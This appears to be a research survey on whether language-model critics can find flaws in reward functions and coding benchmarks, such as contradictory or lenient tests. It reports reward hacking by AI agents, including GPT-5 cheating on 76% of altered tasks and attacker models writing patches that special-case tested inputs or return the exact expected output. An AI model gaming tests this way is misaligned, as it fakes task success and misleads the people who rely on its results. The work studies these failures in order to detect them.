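Other controls removed parts of the feedback. In one, the model saw the success rate and average reward, but no warnings or list of common mistakes. In another, it also saw the list, but no warnings about the specific reward.

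| Feedback to the model | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, list and warnings | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 86.7 ± 28.5 |
| Numbers and list | 87.6 ± 30.6 | 70.7 ± 42.9 |
| Numbers only | 68.6 ± 38.9 | 11.5 ± 10.1 |

Numbers from the trial run alone helped the critic little. On KeyCorridor, agents did worse on average with rewards rewritten using only these numbers than with the model's first attempts. A likely reason, described in *RDA* (2026), is that different failures can produce similar scores, so the critic can't tell from the scores what to fix. Adding the list raised the KeyCorridor result by 59 points, a difference too large to put down to chance. Adding the live warnings raised the averages by another 10 and 16 points, but those gains could easily be due to chance.

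The list is the same for every reward, so a developer can put it in the first prompt, before any trial. In the latest version of their paper, Wang and colleagues gave the one-attempt condition this list and a complete description of the interface. They compared it with refinement on both tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of the six comparisons showed a reliable benefit from refinement after correction for multiple testing. With the complete description, misreadings of the interface disappeared; an automatic check found no undocumented fields or invalid actions in any function.

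Trial evidence may still help a critic. When results vary by 40 points from seed to seed, ten seeds per condition can only distinguish a difference from chance if it is nearly 40 points or more, and the correction raises that threshold. But the jump from 58.3% to 97.6% doesn't measure the effect of the trial run, because it compares a poorly informed first attempt with a better informed revision.

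Trial runs can also be used more simply, to choose among reward functions without diagnosing their flaws. Wang and colleagues had the model write three functions independently, gave each a 500-episode trial and trained fully on the best. This took the same number of episodes as refinement and reached 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. These results are roughly what we would expect from choosing the best of three. If a first attempt on DoorKey works 58.3% of the time and otherwise fails, at least one of three independent attempts works 1 − 0.417³, or 93%, of the time. The same calculation for KeyCorridor gives 67%. The differences from refinement, 5 and 27 points, could again be due to chance.

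Picking the best of several independent attempts stops working when almost all of them fail. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had a model write both the reward and the code that determines what the agent observes. On a grid task of placing one object next to another, 30 independent attempts averaged 2.1% success, and even the best fell far short of the 97% that their system reached by revising earlier attempts over 30 rounds. Ma and colleagues also found that two rounds of 16 candidates beat 32 candidates written at once. Feedback from training therefore seems most useful when the model's first attempts rarely come close, and when the search continues for many rounds.

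### Flat scores

The shaping rule is meant to catch the flat scores that inefficient rewards produce. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell from 93% to 64% in a test with three seeds. But rewriting the reward doesn't help if the flat score has another cause.

An agent may fail because it cannot observe what it needs. When Jaswal and colleagues let their system revise only the reward, agents reached 19% on the object-placing task and 1% on a harder one with several rooms. When the system could also change the observations, agents reached 99% and 85%. In such cases, a critic that can edit only the reward would keep rewriting code that was not the main problem.

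The agent may also just need more training. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop forward. With the simulator's own reward, it scored 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600. Wang and colleagues' loop also used 1,600 episodes, including 600 for trials to diagnose the reward, and its final agent scored 525. Those 600 episodes would have done more good as ordinary training.

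### False alarms

Without the reward-hacking rule, success in the three-seed test rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor and stayed about the same on DoorKey-8×8. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the rule triggers needless rewrites.

An agent halfway through learning DoorKey could trigger the rule even though nothing is wrong with the reward. In every episode it might fetch the key, for a bonus of 0.2, and open the door, for 0.3, but reach the goal only one time in ten. Its average reward would be close to 0.6 and its success rate 10%, so the rule would fire. The agent would probably have reached the goal more often with further training, but the model would receive the message "REWARD HACKING DETECTED" and start removing bonuses. A longer trial would give the agent time to get past this stage. KeyCorridor runs with 800-episode trials all reached 100%, against an average of 40% with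 500-episode trials, though again with only three seeds each.

The published loop makes a bad rewrite more harmful because it always continues from the latest version, even when an earlier function did better. The third rewrite also goes into full training without a trial of its own. Eureka keeps the best function found so far, and *R^2E* (2026) describes a system that keeps a pool of functions for reference. The system in *MLREF* (2026) returns to its previous best design when a revised reward fails to run. Sun and colleagues saw the need for such safeguards in CARD, where a third revision made results considerably worse on two tasks. They suspect the model made unwanted changes to rewards that already worked.

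However, the evidence for false alarms on KeyCorridor is weaker than it looks. In the same test, removing the plateau rule lowered success from 71% to 18%, although that rule can't fire in a 500-episode trial. If removing a rule that does nothing can shift the result by 53 points, a rise of 29 points may also be due to chance. Changing the threshold of the reward-hacking rule also gave evidence against false alarms. A lower threshold should cause more alarms, but KeyCorridor agents averaged 74% with a lower threshold and 48% with a higher one.

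The evidence for false alarms on locomotion tasks is much stronger. Hopper and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, have no finish line, so the program recorded a success rate of zero in every trial. HalfCheetah's average reward was around 2,000. The rule therefore fired in every round, and the model kept removing parts of the reward that had been helping. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether reward is rising or falling during the trial. This stopped the false alarms, but refinement still didn't reliably beat a single attempt on either task.

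An earlier version of the paper also reported an audit of 49 reward functions, which compared predicted fault types with reference labels. Predictions of flooding or a misread interface were right in 32 of 34 cases (94%). Accuracy over all categories was 71.4%, and recall for flooding was 0.65, so about a third of the flooded rewards got some other label. The authors had created both the categories and the reference labels. The latest version omits these figures and treats the audit as descriptive. The audit also covered the reward functions themselves, not the live warnings, so 94% is not the chance that a warning during training is correct.

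### Flaws that a trial run does not show

A trial run exposes a flaw when the agent's behaviour lowers some measure of success that is separate from the reward. For example, an agent that circles earns high reward but almost never succeeds. But the agent that wanders until the last possible step before reaching the goal succeeds every time, so a loop like Wang and colleagues' would stop and accept the reward. Episode lengths would reveal the delay, but only if someone had thought to record them.

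The trial also covers only one environment and a limited amount of training. An exploit as hard to stumble on as the goal in DoorKey would rarely turn up in 500 episodes, though a longer run might find it. If the trial environment lacks a shortcut that exists in the final training environment, no number of episodes will reveal it. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes such a test without a language model. A search program selects a reward in one environment, and the researchers then try it against an exploit that the environment did not contain.

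The critic's job is hardest when the only measure of success is the score that may be flawed. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to repeatedly rewrite programs to raise a user-defined score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it, describes a critic that reads the scoring setup before the run. The critic was good at finding common loopholes, but new ones still often appeared during the run. In one, the program created its own type of list and changed what "length" meant. The trick could not be detected from the score, which it was meant to raise, so a user had to find it by looking at the program.

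## Can a critic tell when a task's instructions and its tests disagree?

A programming task specifies what its author wanted in at least two places, the instructions and the tests, and often in a third, a reference solution. When these contradict one another, at least one is wrong. A critic can look for contradictions before any agent attempts the task, and it doesn't have to predict how a policy will respond to the reward, which was the weak point when critics read only the reward code.

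Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which measure finished models. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a typical benchmark task combines instructions, a software environment and hidden tests, and developers build training tasks in the same format. A broken task distorts a published score when it is in a benchmark, but changes the model when it is used in training. If no correct solution can pass the tests, only attempts that cheat earn a reward.

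### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench takes bug reports from open-source projects and scores a model's fix with the tests from the original human fix. Its "Verified" version has 500 tasks that engineers screened in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of them, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

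In one of these tasks, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called "get_annotation" that the instructions never mention, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the original fix solved three problems with a function in the mathematics library SymPy. The instructions describe only one of them, but the tests check all three.

People did the judging in this audit. Models only helped to pick the tasks, based on o3's failures, and to test whether other models had memorized the solutions. Picking tasks from o3's failures finds false rejects but few false accepts, because a task with lenient tests usually looks solved. Finding lenient tests takes a different search, such as the one in *TestJack* (2026), which starts from solutions that passed. The 59.4% figure also can't be assumed to hold for the other 362 tasks, which the audit didn't review.

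OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes this second audit, in which models did much more of the work. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and earlier attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Agents built on OpenAI's Codex then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to the code and the ability to run tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decisions, marking 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, forming a view before seeing the models' analysis. They marked 249 as broken (34.1% of all public tasks).

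The engineers and the agents found broadly the same kinds of fault. The largest difference was in tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. However, the engineers looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit doesn't measure the number of flaws in the other 445.

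### BenchGuard: four parts of a task in one prompt

Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, left the search to language models. Their system, BenchGuard, puts the instructions, the reference solution, the evaluation script and the environment's configuration into a single prompt. The prompt takes the model through six phases:

1. Work out from the instructions what output the task requires.
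2. Trace the reference solution line by line and compare it with the instructions.
3. Trace the evaluation script and check that it measures what the instructions require.
4. Look for missing or contradictory requirements, ignoring details that an agent could find by opening the files.
5. Check the environment for wrong paths, missing packages and resource limits.
6. Merge findings that one fix would resolve, split findings that need separate fixes, and report what is left with evidence and a confidence score.

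The model assigns each finding to one of 14 kinds of defect in four categories.

| Where the fault lies | Kinds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 3 | Wrong formula, wrong data |
| Evaluation script | 5 | Rejects valid formats, tolerance too strict |
| Instructions | 3 | Missing requirement, contradiction, impossible task |
| Environment | 3 | Missing package, wrong path |

Tu and colleagues first tried the system on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 tasks in scientific data analysis that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed. The audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. One task's instructions name the data file "ecg_1000hz.csv", while the reference solution reads "bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv". Another task requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the evaluation script searches the list for ordinary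 drug names such as "Foscarnet". Each part looks fine by itself, which may be why the reviewers missed these mismatches.

From the four parts alone, Claude Opus 4.6 found ten of the 12 defects and four other models found seven each. These figures don't measure true recall (the share of all real defects that a critic finds), because the list of 12 came from the audit itself and leaves out any defects the audit missed. If the benchmark contained 24 defects, ten would be 42% of them.

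BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, gives a fairer test because independent experts had revised 17 of 50 tasks without using BenchGuard. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 separate issues. For 20 of the 24, at least one of five models identified the issue exactly, which is the 83.3% that the paper reports. The best single model identified 13 (54.2%), and three or more models agreed on only 11 (45.8%). Another language model matched findings to issues. Tu and colleagues checked its exact matches by hand and found no mistakes, although two other models doing the same matching counted 19 and 17 matches instead of 20.

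Pooling the findings of five models also adds up their false alarms. The five reported 383 findings on the 50 tasks, and 272 of these didn't match any expert revision, even loosely. Some were still real discoveries. In one task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions don't mention, which all five models reported and the experts had missed. But Tu and colleagues classed only 24 of the 272 as strong inconsistencies, all from five tasks. Most of the others were complaints about scoring with no demonstrated harm, or objections to defensible scientific choices. A person can sort such a list in under an hour.

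### Auto Benchmark Audit: a wider search

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single prompt with an agent that can open files and run commands. The agent, called Auto Benchmark Audit, runs on Claude Opus 4.7. For every task, it assesses whether most of five experienced developers would write a solution that passes the tests if they read the instructions without seeing those tests. The agent rates a flaw as major if no amount of expertise could make up for what is missing or misleading, and minor if a competent developer could work it out with some effort.

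The agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported a major flaw in 25.7% of them and only minor flaws in another 15.1%. The rate of major flaws ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

To check precision, reviewers examined 56 of the major findings. They fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks, none of them in medicine or safety, the areas where the agent reported the most flaws. The 25.7% is therefore the share of tasks in which one critic reported a major flaw, and the share that actually have one could be quite different.

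There is also some evidence on recall from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Its maintainers had fixed 21 issues without seeing the audit. The agent found 14 of them exactly and three more in part, but for this comparison it could also read records of other agents' attempts. Across eight benchmarks, when the agent worked without such records, it rated as major only about half of the flaws it had rated major with them. The records also seem to improve precision. Reviewers fully agreed with 92% of a sample of 25 findings on SWE-bench Verified that drew on them.

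The agent, using only the task files, reported major flaws in 21 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and minor flaws in another 36. OpenAI's engineers had found 82 flawed tasks in a subset of the same benchmark. The agent flagged 57 tasks in total, so it missed at least 25 of those 82. The two audits used different criteria, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### Contradictions are easier to find than omissions

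The repair of SWE-Bench Pro helps explain what critics miss. In one audit, an agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution without running anything, which flagged 161 tasks after a human check. In a second audit, four agents attempted every task and a language model looked for failures caused by flaws in the task, which added 39 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours judging the flags and rejected them for 45 tasks. Dan and colleagues then reviewed the whole benchmark again, including tasks that neither audit had flagged.

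Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 15 tasks because the instructions contradicted the tests, and the two audits had led to 13 of them. They repaired or discarded 141 because the tests required something that the instructions left out. The audits had led to only 47 of those, and the final review led to the other 94. Many of the 94 repairs were short additions, such as an exact string or the order of some values, so these tasks may not all have been broken. Still, the difference makes sense, because a critic can see a contradiction by comparing two statements, but to find an omission it has to check, for every assertion in the tests, whether a reader of the instructions could have known about it.

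One of the omissions was discovered only when agents tried the task. Two agents followed the instructions and reported an application's name as "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". The reference solution removes the ".app" ending, a step missing from the instructions. Such gaps are common in new benchmarks too. *CodeAssay* (2026) describes an audit that found unstated requirements in 28 of 138 candidate tasks.

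### Breaking tests on purpose

None of these audits has a complete answer key, but researchers can get one by planting the flaws themselves. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used a language model to alter the tests of existing tasks in one of two ways. A "one-off" change replaces a single expected value, for example requiring f(2) = 5 instead of f(2) = 4. A "conflicting" change keeps the original assertion and adds a second one that contradicts it. Both the original fix and the unrepaired program should fail the altered tests. Zhong and colleagues checked this on the SWE-bench tasks and discarded 8.8% of the one-off changes because one of the two passed.

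Some SWE-bench tasks were altered so that their tests contradict their instructions. They were designed to measure cheating, since an agent can pass them only by violating the instructions. GPT-5, a model from 2025, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. The altered tasks are just as useful for testing a critic, which should report a conflict in the altered version and none in the original.

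The answer key also has faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks because the change had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. Every solution fails when the test file doesn't compile, so the check with two solutions can't detect the problem. OpenAI's engineers found that some of the original tasks are flawed too, so some apparent false alarms may be correct.

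### SpecGuard: a specification written without the tests

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, used one-off changes to test a critic that backs some of its verdicts with formal proofs. It writes them in Lean, a programming language with a small built-in program, the kernel, that checks every step of a proof. Three agents divide the work:

- The **SpecAgent** reads the instructions and the code, but not the tests. It writes a Lean function that computes the intended output for any input.
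- The **TestAgent** translates the tests into Lean, recording the inputs, the setup and the required result of each assertion. Its prompt forbids it to repair or judge them.
- The **Certifier** writes a connector, which turns each test's scenario into an input for the SpecAgent's function and compares the output with the required result. If the function can't represent the scenario, the connector has to return "none".

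For example, the instructions for one task from the web framework Django are about a function that should write years with four digits, but the altered test requires "001" for the year 1.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Specification | Write the year as text and add zeros on the left until it has four characters |
| Test | For the year 1, the output must be "001" |
| Connector | Run the specification on 1 and compare the result with "001" |
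| Result | "0001" is not "001", so the test fails |

The theorem that Lean checks amounts to

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f),

or "there is no implementation f that satisfies both the specification and the tests". The proof is short. Suppose such an f existed. Because it satisfies the specification, f(1) = "0001". Because it passes the test, f(1) = "001". These are different strings, so f can't exist. Lean only has to run the specification on the test's inputs and compare the results, with no search for a clever argument. Most of the difficulty is in writing three pieces of Lean that fit together. One specification in the study has 192 lines, most of them for reading dates in three formats.

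### Why independence matters, and what the proof assumes

If the SpecAgent could read the altered test, it might write a specification that also produces "001", which would hide the conflict. Keeping the tests from it prevents this. The separation is incomplete, because the SpecAgent's prompt refers to example inputs that indicate which behaviour matters, though without the expected results. One model also plays all three roles in each run. It can still misread the instructions, but the TestAgent's job is to copy what the tests require, so the same misreading is less likely to appear in both the specification and the TestAgent's output.

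The kernel checks the theorem about the Lean code, but nobody has proved that the Lean code faithfully represents the task. Biyani and Dvijotham explicitly assume that it does. For this assumption to hold, the specification has to match the instructions, the translated tests have to match the real ones, and the connector has to feed in the scenario that the test describes.

The SpecAgent's function returns exactly one output for each input, while instructions often allow several. If the instructions are to sort some records but don't give the order, a specification that sorts in ascending order will conflict with a test that requires descending order. Lean would certify this conflict even though a correct solution could pass the test. The flaw is that the instructions omit the order, and a repair based on the certificate might change the test when only the instructions needed clarifying.

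SpecGuard also assumes that the instructions are right and the tests may be wrong. That suits a setting where an attacker or a careless edit corrupts the tests, but in ordinary tasks the mistake can be in either one. Dan and colleagues resolved ten of their 15 contradictions by correcting the instructions. In such cases, a certificate is evidence of a disagreement, but the developer has to work out whether to change the instructions or the tests.

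### Results on 349 corrupted tasks

Biyani and Dvijotham ran SpecGuard with four models on 349 altered SWE-bench tasks, and on the originals to measure false alarms. For comparison, they used GPT-5.6 Sol as an ordinary judge that could read the instructions, code and tests and run commands. Its verdict was the majority of five votes. All figures are percentages.

| Critic | Detected | Certified by Lean | Wrongly cleared | Inconclusive | False alarms |
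|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5 | 47.0 | 4.3 | 25.2 | 3.4 |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 8.6 | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2 | – | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

Every certified conflict also counts as detected. In the other detected conflicts, the specification disagreed with a test when the system ran it, but the system could not complete the proof. Different models had the highest detection rate (72.8%) and the highest certification rate (51.1%).

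With the same model, SpecGuard detected slightly fewer conflicts than the judge and raised more false alarms on the 349 original tasks (about 21, against the judge's eight). But it wrongly cleared fewer corrupted tasks. The judge cleared every corrupted task whose conflict it missed, while SpecGuard cleared only 8.1% of the corrupted tasks and returned "inconclusive" on another 34.9%. SpecGuard cost $0.26 per task and the judge $0.84.

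The proofs themselves don't seem to improve detection. Biyani and Dvijotham built a version without proofs, in which the model writes the specification in Python and a program runs it. This version needed both the original and the altered tests to identify the disputed assertion. It detected 74.8% of the conflicts, compared with 73.9% for SpecGuard when given the same extra information. Lean's advantage is that other people can recheck the result without trusting the model that produced it. Outside an experiment, developers seldom have a clean copy of the tests to compare with, so the lower figures in the table are the relevant ones for practical use.

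### The value of an inconclusive verdict

A critic that must answer "conflict" or "no conflict" will approve some tasks it can't judge. A third verdict, "inconclusive", separates those tasks so the developer can decide what to do with them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, withholding only the tasks with a detected conflict stops 57.0% of the corrupted tasks and 6% of the sound ones. SpecGuard then does no better than the judge, since it lets through 43.0% of the corrupted tasks, compared with 39.8% for the judge. Withholding the inconclusive tasks as well stops about 92% of the corrupted tasks, but also about 24% of the sound ones.

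The better policy depends on what the tasks are for. Someone with plenty of training tasks may be willing to discard a quarter of the sound ones, while a benchmark maintainer with a few hundred tasks would probably send the inconclusive cases to an engineer.

Some tasks should get an inconclusive verdict because their instructions don't determine the behaviour being tested. In one, the instructions concern the dimensions of matrices when a program stacks them, but the altered assertion changes the expected value of an entry in a matrix product from 6 to 8. The specification only computes dimensions, so the connector returned "none". Biyani and Dvijotham found that 51 of the 349 altered assertions concerned behaviour that the instructions don't determine. SpecGuard was inconclusive on 56.9% of these but certified a conflict on 32.0%. Those conflict verdicts are correct, because the researchers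 did corrupt the tests, but the instructions alone don't justify them.

SpecGuard's results also varied with the kind of task. When the answer depended only on explicit inputs, it certified 63.4% of the conflicts and gave a wrong verdict on 0.8%. When the answer depended on stored test data, certification fell to 25.0% and wrong verdicts rose to 27.4%. Tasks that needed a heavy algorithm mostly ended as inconclusive (68.9%), which is much safer than a wrong verdict, and only 2.2% ended in a wrong verdict.

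The judge could also return "inconclusive", but none of its majority verdicts on the corrupted tasks were inconclusive. The set-up may partly explain this. The prompt allowed "inconclusive" only when a specific obstacle prevented a decision, not as a middle verdict, and majority voting removes the occasional doubtful vote. Reporting how the judge's five votes split might have shown more uncertainty, but the study didn't test this.

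### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

An annotator with experience in Lean examined 60 certificates, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful to the task, two weak and six spurious. All 15 from Claude Fable 5 were faithful. Four of the spurious certificates came from Kimi K3 and two came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

All 60 certificates came from corrupted tasks, so the verdict was correct even when the certificate was spurious. In a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, the altered test requires an error where the program should save a file normally. The specification could not represent an error, so the Certifier wrote a connector that returns "false" regardless of what the test requires. Lean accepted the proof, but it would have accepted the same proof for any required result.

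Translation also caused most of the wrong verdicts. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 99 of them and traced 69% to the connector, 20% to the specification, 8% to the translated tests and none to the proof checking. For simple problems, SpecGuard can now usually write a correct specification. On 187 competition-style tasks, Lean proved 180 of its specifications equivalent to ones written by human experts.

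### Conflicts that nobody planted

Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real conflicts from Python projects on GitHub, where people had reported a wrong test in 2026. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard flagged conflicts in nine tasks, eight of them with Lean certificates, cleared one, and was inconclusive on twelve. Its 41% detection rate is lower than the 57% on the corrupted tasks, but with 22 cases the difference could be due to chance.

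The researchers wrote the task descriptions from records of what the developers intended, including discussions. Those descriptions may cover the disputed behaviour more clearly than ordinary instructions would, and so make the conflicts easier to detect. Somebody had also already noticed each conflict. All 22 are genuine, so they provide no evidence about false alarms on everyday projects.

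## Can a critic find tests that reward wrong answers?

Most of the flaws in the previous section lead to false rejects. Tests can also be too lenient and reward wrong solutions. This is harder for a critic to see by reading, since a lenient test leaves part of the task unchecked without contradicting the instructions.

A more direct method is to ask a language model to write a solution that passes the tests without doing the task, and then run it. A pass suggests that the tests have a hole. Suppose, for example, that the only test for the Django task about writing years with four digits requires "0001" for the year 1.

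| Program | Year 1 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0001 | 0020 |
| Special case: always returns "0001" | 0001 | 0001 |
| Partial fix: puts three zeros before any year | 0001 | 00020 |

All three programs pass. Special-casing a tested input and fixing only part of the problem are common exploits, and here a second test for the year 20 would catch both. But running the test shows only that a program passes, so someone still has to establish that the program is wrong.

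### Comparing a pass with the reference solution

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacking model saw the instructions, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, with a note that the exploit must not be this fix. It proposed up to three patches (sets of changes to the code) per task, and Rajan ran the ones in which it had expressed enough confidence. Each patch that passed then went through a comparison in two stages:

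1. A program compares the changed lines with those in the reference solution, ignoring spaces, comments and one trivial difference in Python style. If they match, the "exploit" is the correct fix.
2. For the remaining patches, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a script that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and it marks the inputs that the instructions describe. The script runs twice on the reference solution, to discard inputs with unstable results, and once on each patch.

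A task counts as hackable if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the reference solution on any input.

As the attacker, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 25 patches that passed the tests, across 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, every passing patch was the correct fix, which leaves 11 hackable tasks (22.4%). Counting those three tasks as hackable would give 28.6%, the figure in the first version of the paper. One exploit returned the exact text that the test expected, whatever data it received.

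### The rate depends on the attacker

Rajan repeated the audit with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and then again without showing it the reference solution. The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages over three runs.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Hackable on an input that the instructions describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
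| Sonnet 5.5, no reference solution | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so the rise in the share of tasks found hackable, from 22.4% to 57.8%, comes from differences in the attacker. The three runs with the reference solution found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks, but not always the same ones, and together they found 35 (71%). A low rate may therefore mean that the tests are good, or that the attacker was weak or stopped early.

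Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker can see the scoring code. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used several models to attack 102 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 69.9% of attempts without seeing the scoring code and in 99.3% with it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 23.2% and 83.3%.

A policy in training doesn't normally see the reference solution or hidden tests, so Rajan's 32.0% is closer to its situation than 57.8%, though the attacker in the 32.0% result still saw the tests. But a policy makes far more than three attempts per task.

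Careful human review doesn't catch all of these flaws either. Rajan tried to exploit a sample of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, which engineers had already reviewed, and confirmed exploits on 23. An exploit counted as confirmed only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. Another 35 tasks had patches that passed the benchmark's tests, but comparison with the reference solution didn't establish whether they were exploits.

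### Correct fixes among the "exploits"

Of Sonnet 5.5's 91 passing patches, 28 (31%) were the correct fix when it could not see the reference solution, compared with 4% when it could see the solution and knew what to avoid. The model labelled one of its patches a "minimal true fix". If a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes is often the right one. The model may also have memorized some fixes, since SWE-bench Verified is old and public.

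An audit that counted every pass as an exploit would therefore report flaws that don't exist. In the runs without the reference solution, it would have labeled 49% of the tasks hackable instead of 32%. If a developer then added tests to block the false exploits, the new tests might reject correct solutions.

Other audits have the same problem and use a model judge to address it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to find shortcuts in 1,968 command-line tasks but didn't let them see the scoring code. A judge read the records of the 4,848 attempts that passed and classed a quarter as honest solutions. The rest, classed as exploits, came from 323 tasks (16%). The researchers checked the first 49 of those tasks by hand and found no false alarms. This is good evidence that the judge is reliable when it flags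 an exploit, but checking only flagged tasks can't reveal exploits that it mistook for honest work. A later audit by Zeng and colleagues found exploits in 22% of 1,860 tasks. Both papers report 3,632 successful exploits, so the difference may lie in how they counted tasks.

Rajan's comparison can also be wrong in the other direction, because a patch can differ from the reference solution and still be acceptable. One bug report concerned version numbers such as "1.14dev", which crashed a comparison function. A passing patch fixed these, but the function still crashed on "1.14rc1", which the reference solution also handles. Whether the patch is an exploit or a modest but honest fix depends on how broadly one interprets the report. Rajan read all of Sonnet 4's passing patches and judged eight tasks (16.3%) to have a clear hack. Nobody read the 179 patches from Sonnet 5.5 that differed from the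 reference solution, so the 57.8% figure is less certain than the small spread between runs suggests. The sample also covers only two of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

### Wrong answers in training data

The same comparison works on solutions that were not written as attacks. SWE-smith is a collection of programming tasks made by adding bugs to working projects. Its developers released 5,016 trajectories (records of an agent's attempts) that they used to train a coding model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They kept each one because its patch passed the tests, so the tests acted as the reward. Rajan ran a sample of these patches next to the reference solutions, then did the same for R2E-Gym, a training set built from real changes to software projects.

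| Result | SWE-smith | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Patches compared by running them | 873 | 485 |
| Differ on an input that the instructions describe | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| Differ only on other inputs | 41% | 59% |
| Judged to be wrong fixes | 6.9% | 5.4% |

The 19.4% is 169 patches. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed each one against the instructions and judged 60 wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. Harmless differences included the order or format of results. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the instructions more closely than the reference solution did, so the flaw was in the task. One of the wrong patches removed security checks from a login service, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have.

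R2E-Gym has more differences on inputs the instructions don't cover because its reference solutions implement real features, which programmers can build in many valid ways. In SWE-smith, the reference solution just reverses the added bug.

How many patches count as wrong depends on the reviewer. A second model reviewed the SWE-smith cases without seeing the first model's verdicts. It agreed on 56 of the 60 patches the first had marked wrong and marked 32 more. The rate of wrong patches is 6.4% if both reviewers have to agree and 10.5% if either is enough. All the models, including those that wrote the comparison scripts, come from one family, so the reviewers could agree partly because they miss the same errors. No person labelled any of the training data. The 12 projects in the SWE-smith sample were not chosen at random, and the comparison can miss a difference if the script doesn't try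 an input that reveals it.

In a newer training set, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the models judged 9 of 384 rewarded patches to be wrong (2.3%). Two of these came from tasks whose tests check only unrelated changes that the original programmers made at the same time. A patch that ignored the instructions would earn full reward on such a task.

### Tests that start from the instructions

*TestJack* describes an audit that relies less on the reference solution. Its reasoning uses three sets of behaviour:

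what the tests check ⊆ what the instructions require ⊆ what the reference solution does.

Here ⊆ means "is contained in". A wrong solution that passes must break a requirement that the tests don't check, so the flaw is a difference between the first two sets. The last two sets differ only in incidental choices in the reference solution, such as the wording of an error message. An audit that looks for any difference from the reference solution will penalize departures from those choices too.

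For each solution that passed, an agent lists the requirements in the instructions, looks for one that the solution may violate, and writes a test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it, the audited solution fails it, and a second agent agrees that the instructions require the behaviour it tests. In one case, the official test checked only that a compressed file was shorter than another. The solution passed by cutting the end off its file, which left the file unreadable.

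The audit rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing solutions (34.4%) across five benchmarks. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and tests written specially for it.

A cheaper version of the system shows why the critic needs to see real attempts. On three of the benchmarks, an agent wrote extra tests after reading only the instructions, the existing tests and the reference solution. These tests caught 13.4% of the solutions that the full audit had rejected. When the system also audited up to three solutions per task and ran the resulting tests on the rest, it caught 72.4%. However, about half of the solutions rejected by the cheaper version had passed the full audit, mainly because the instructions were vague.

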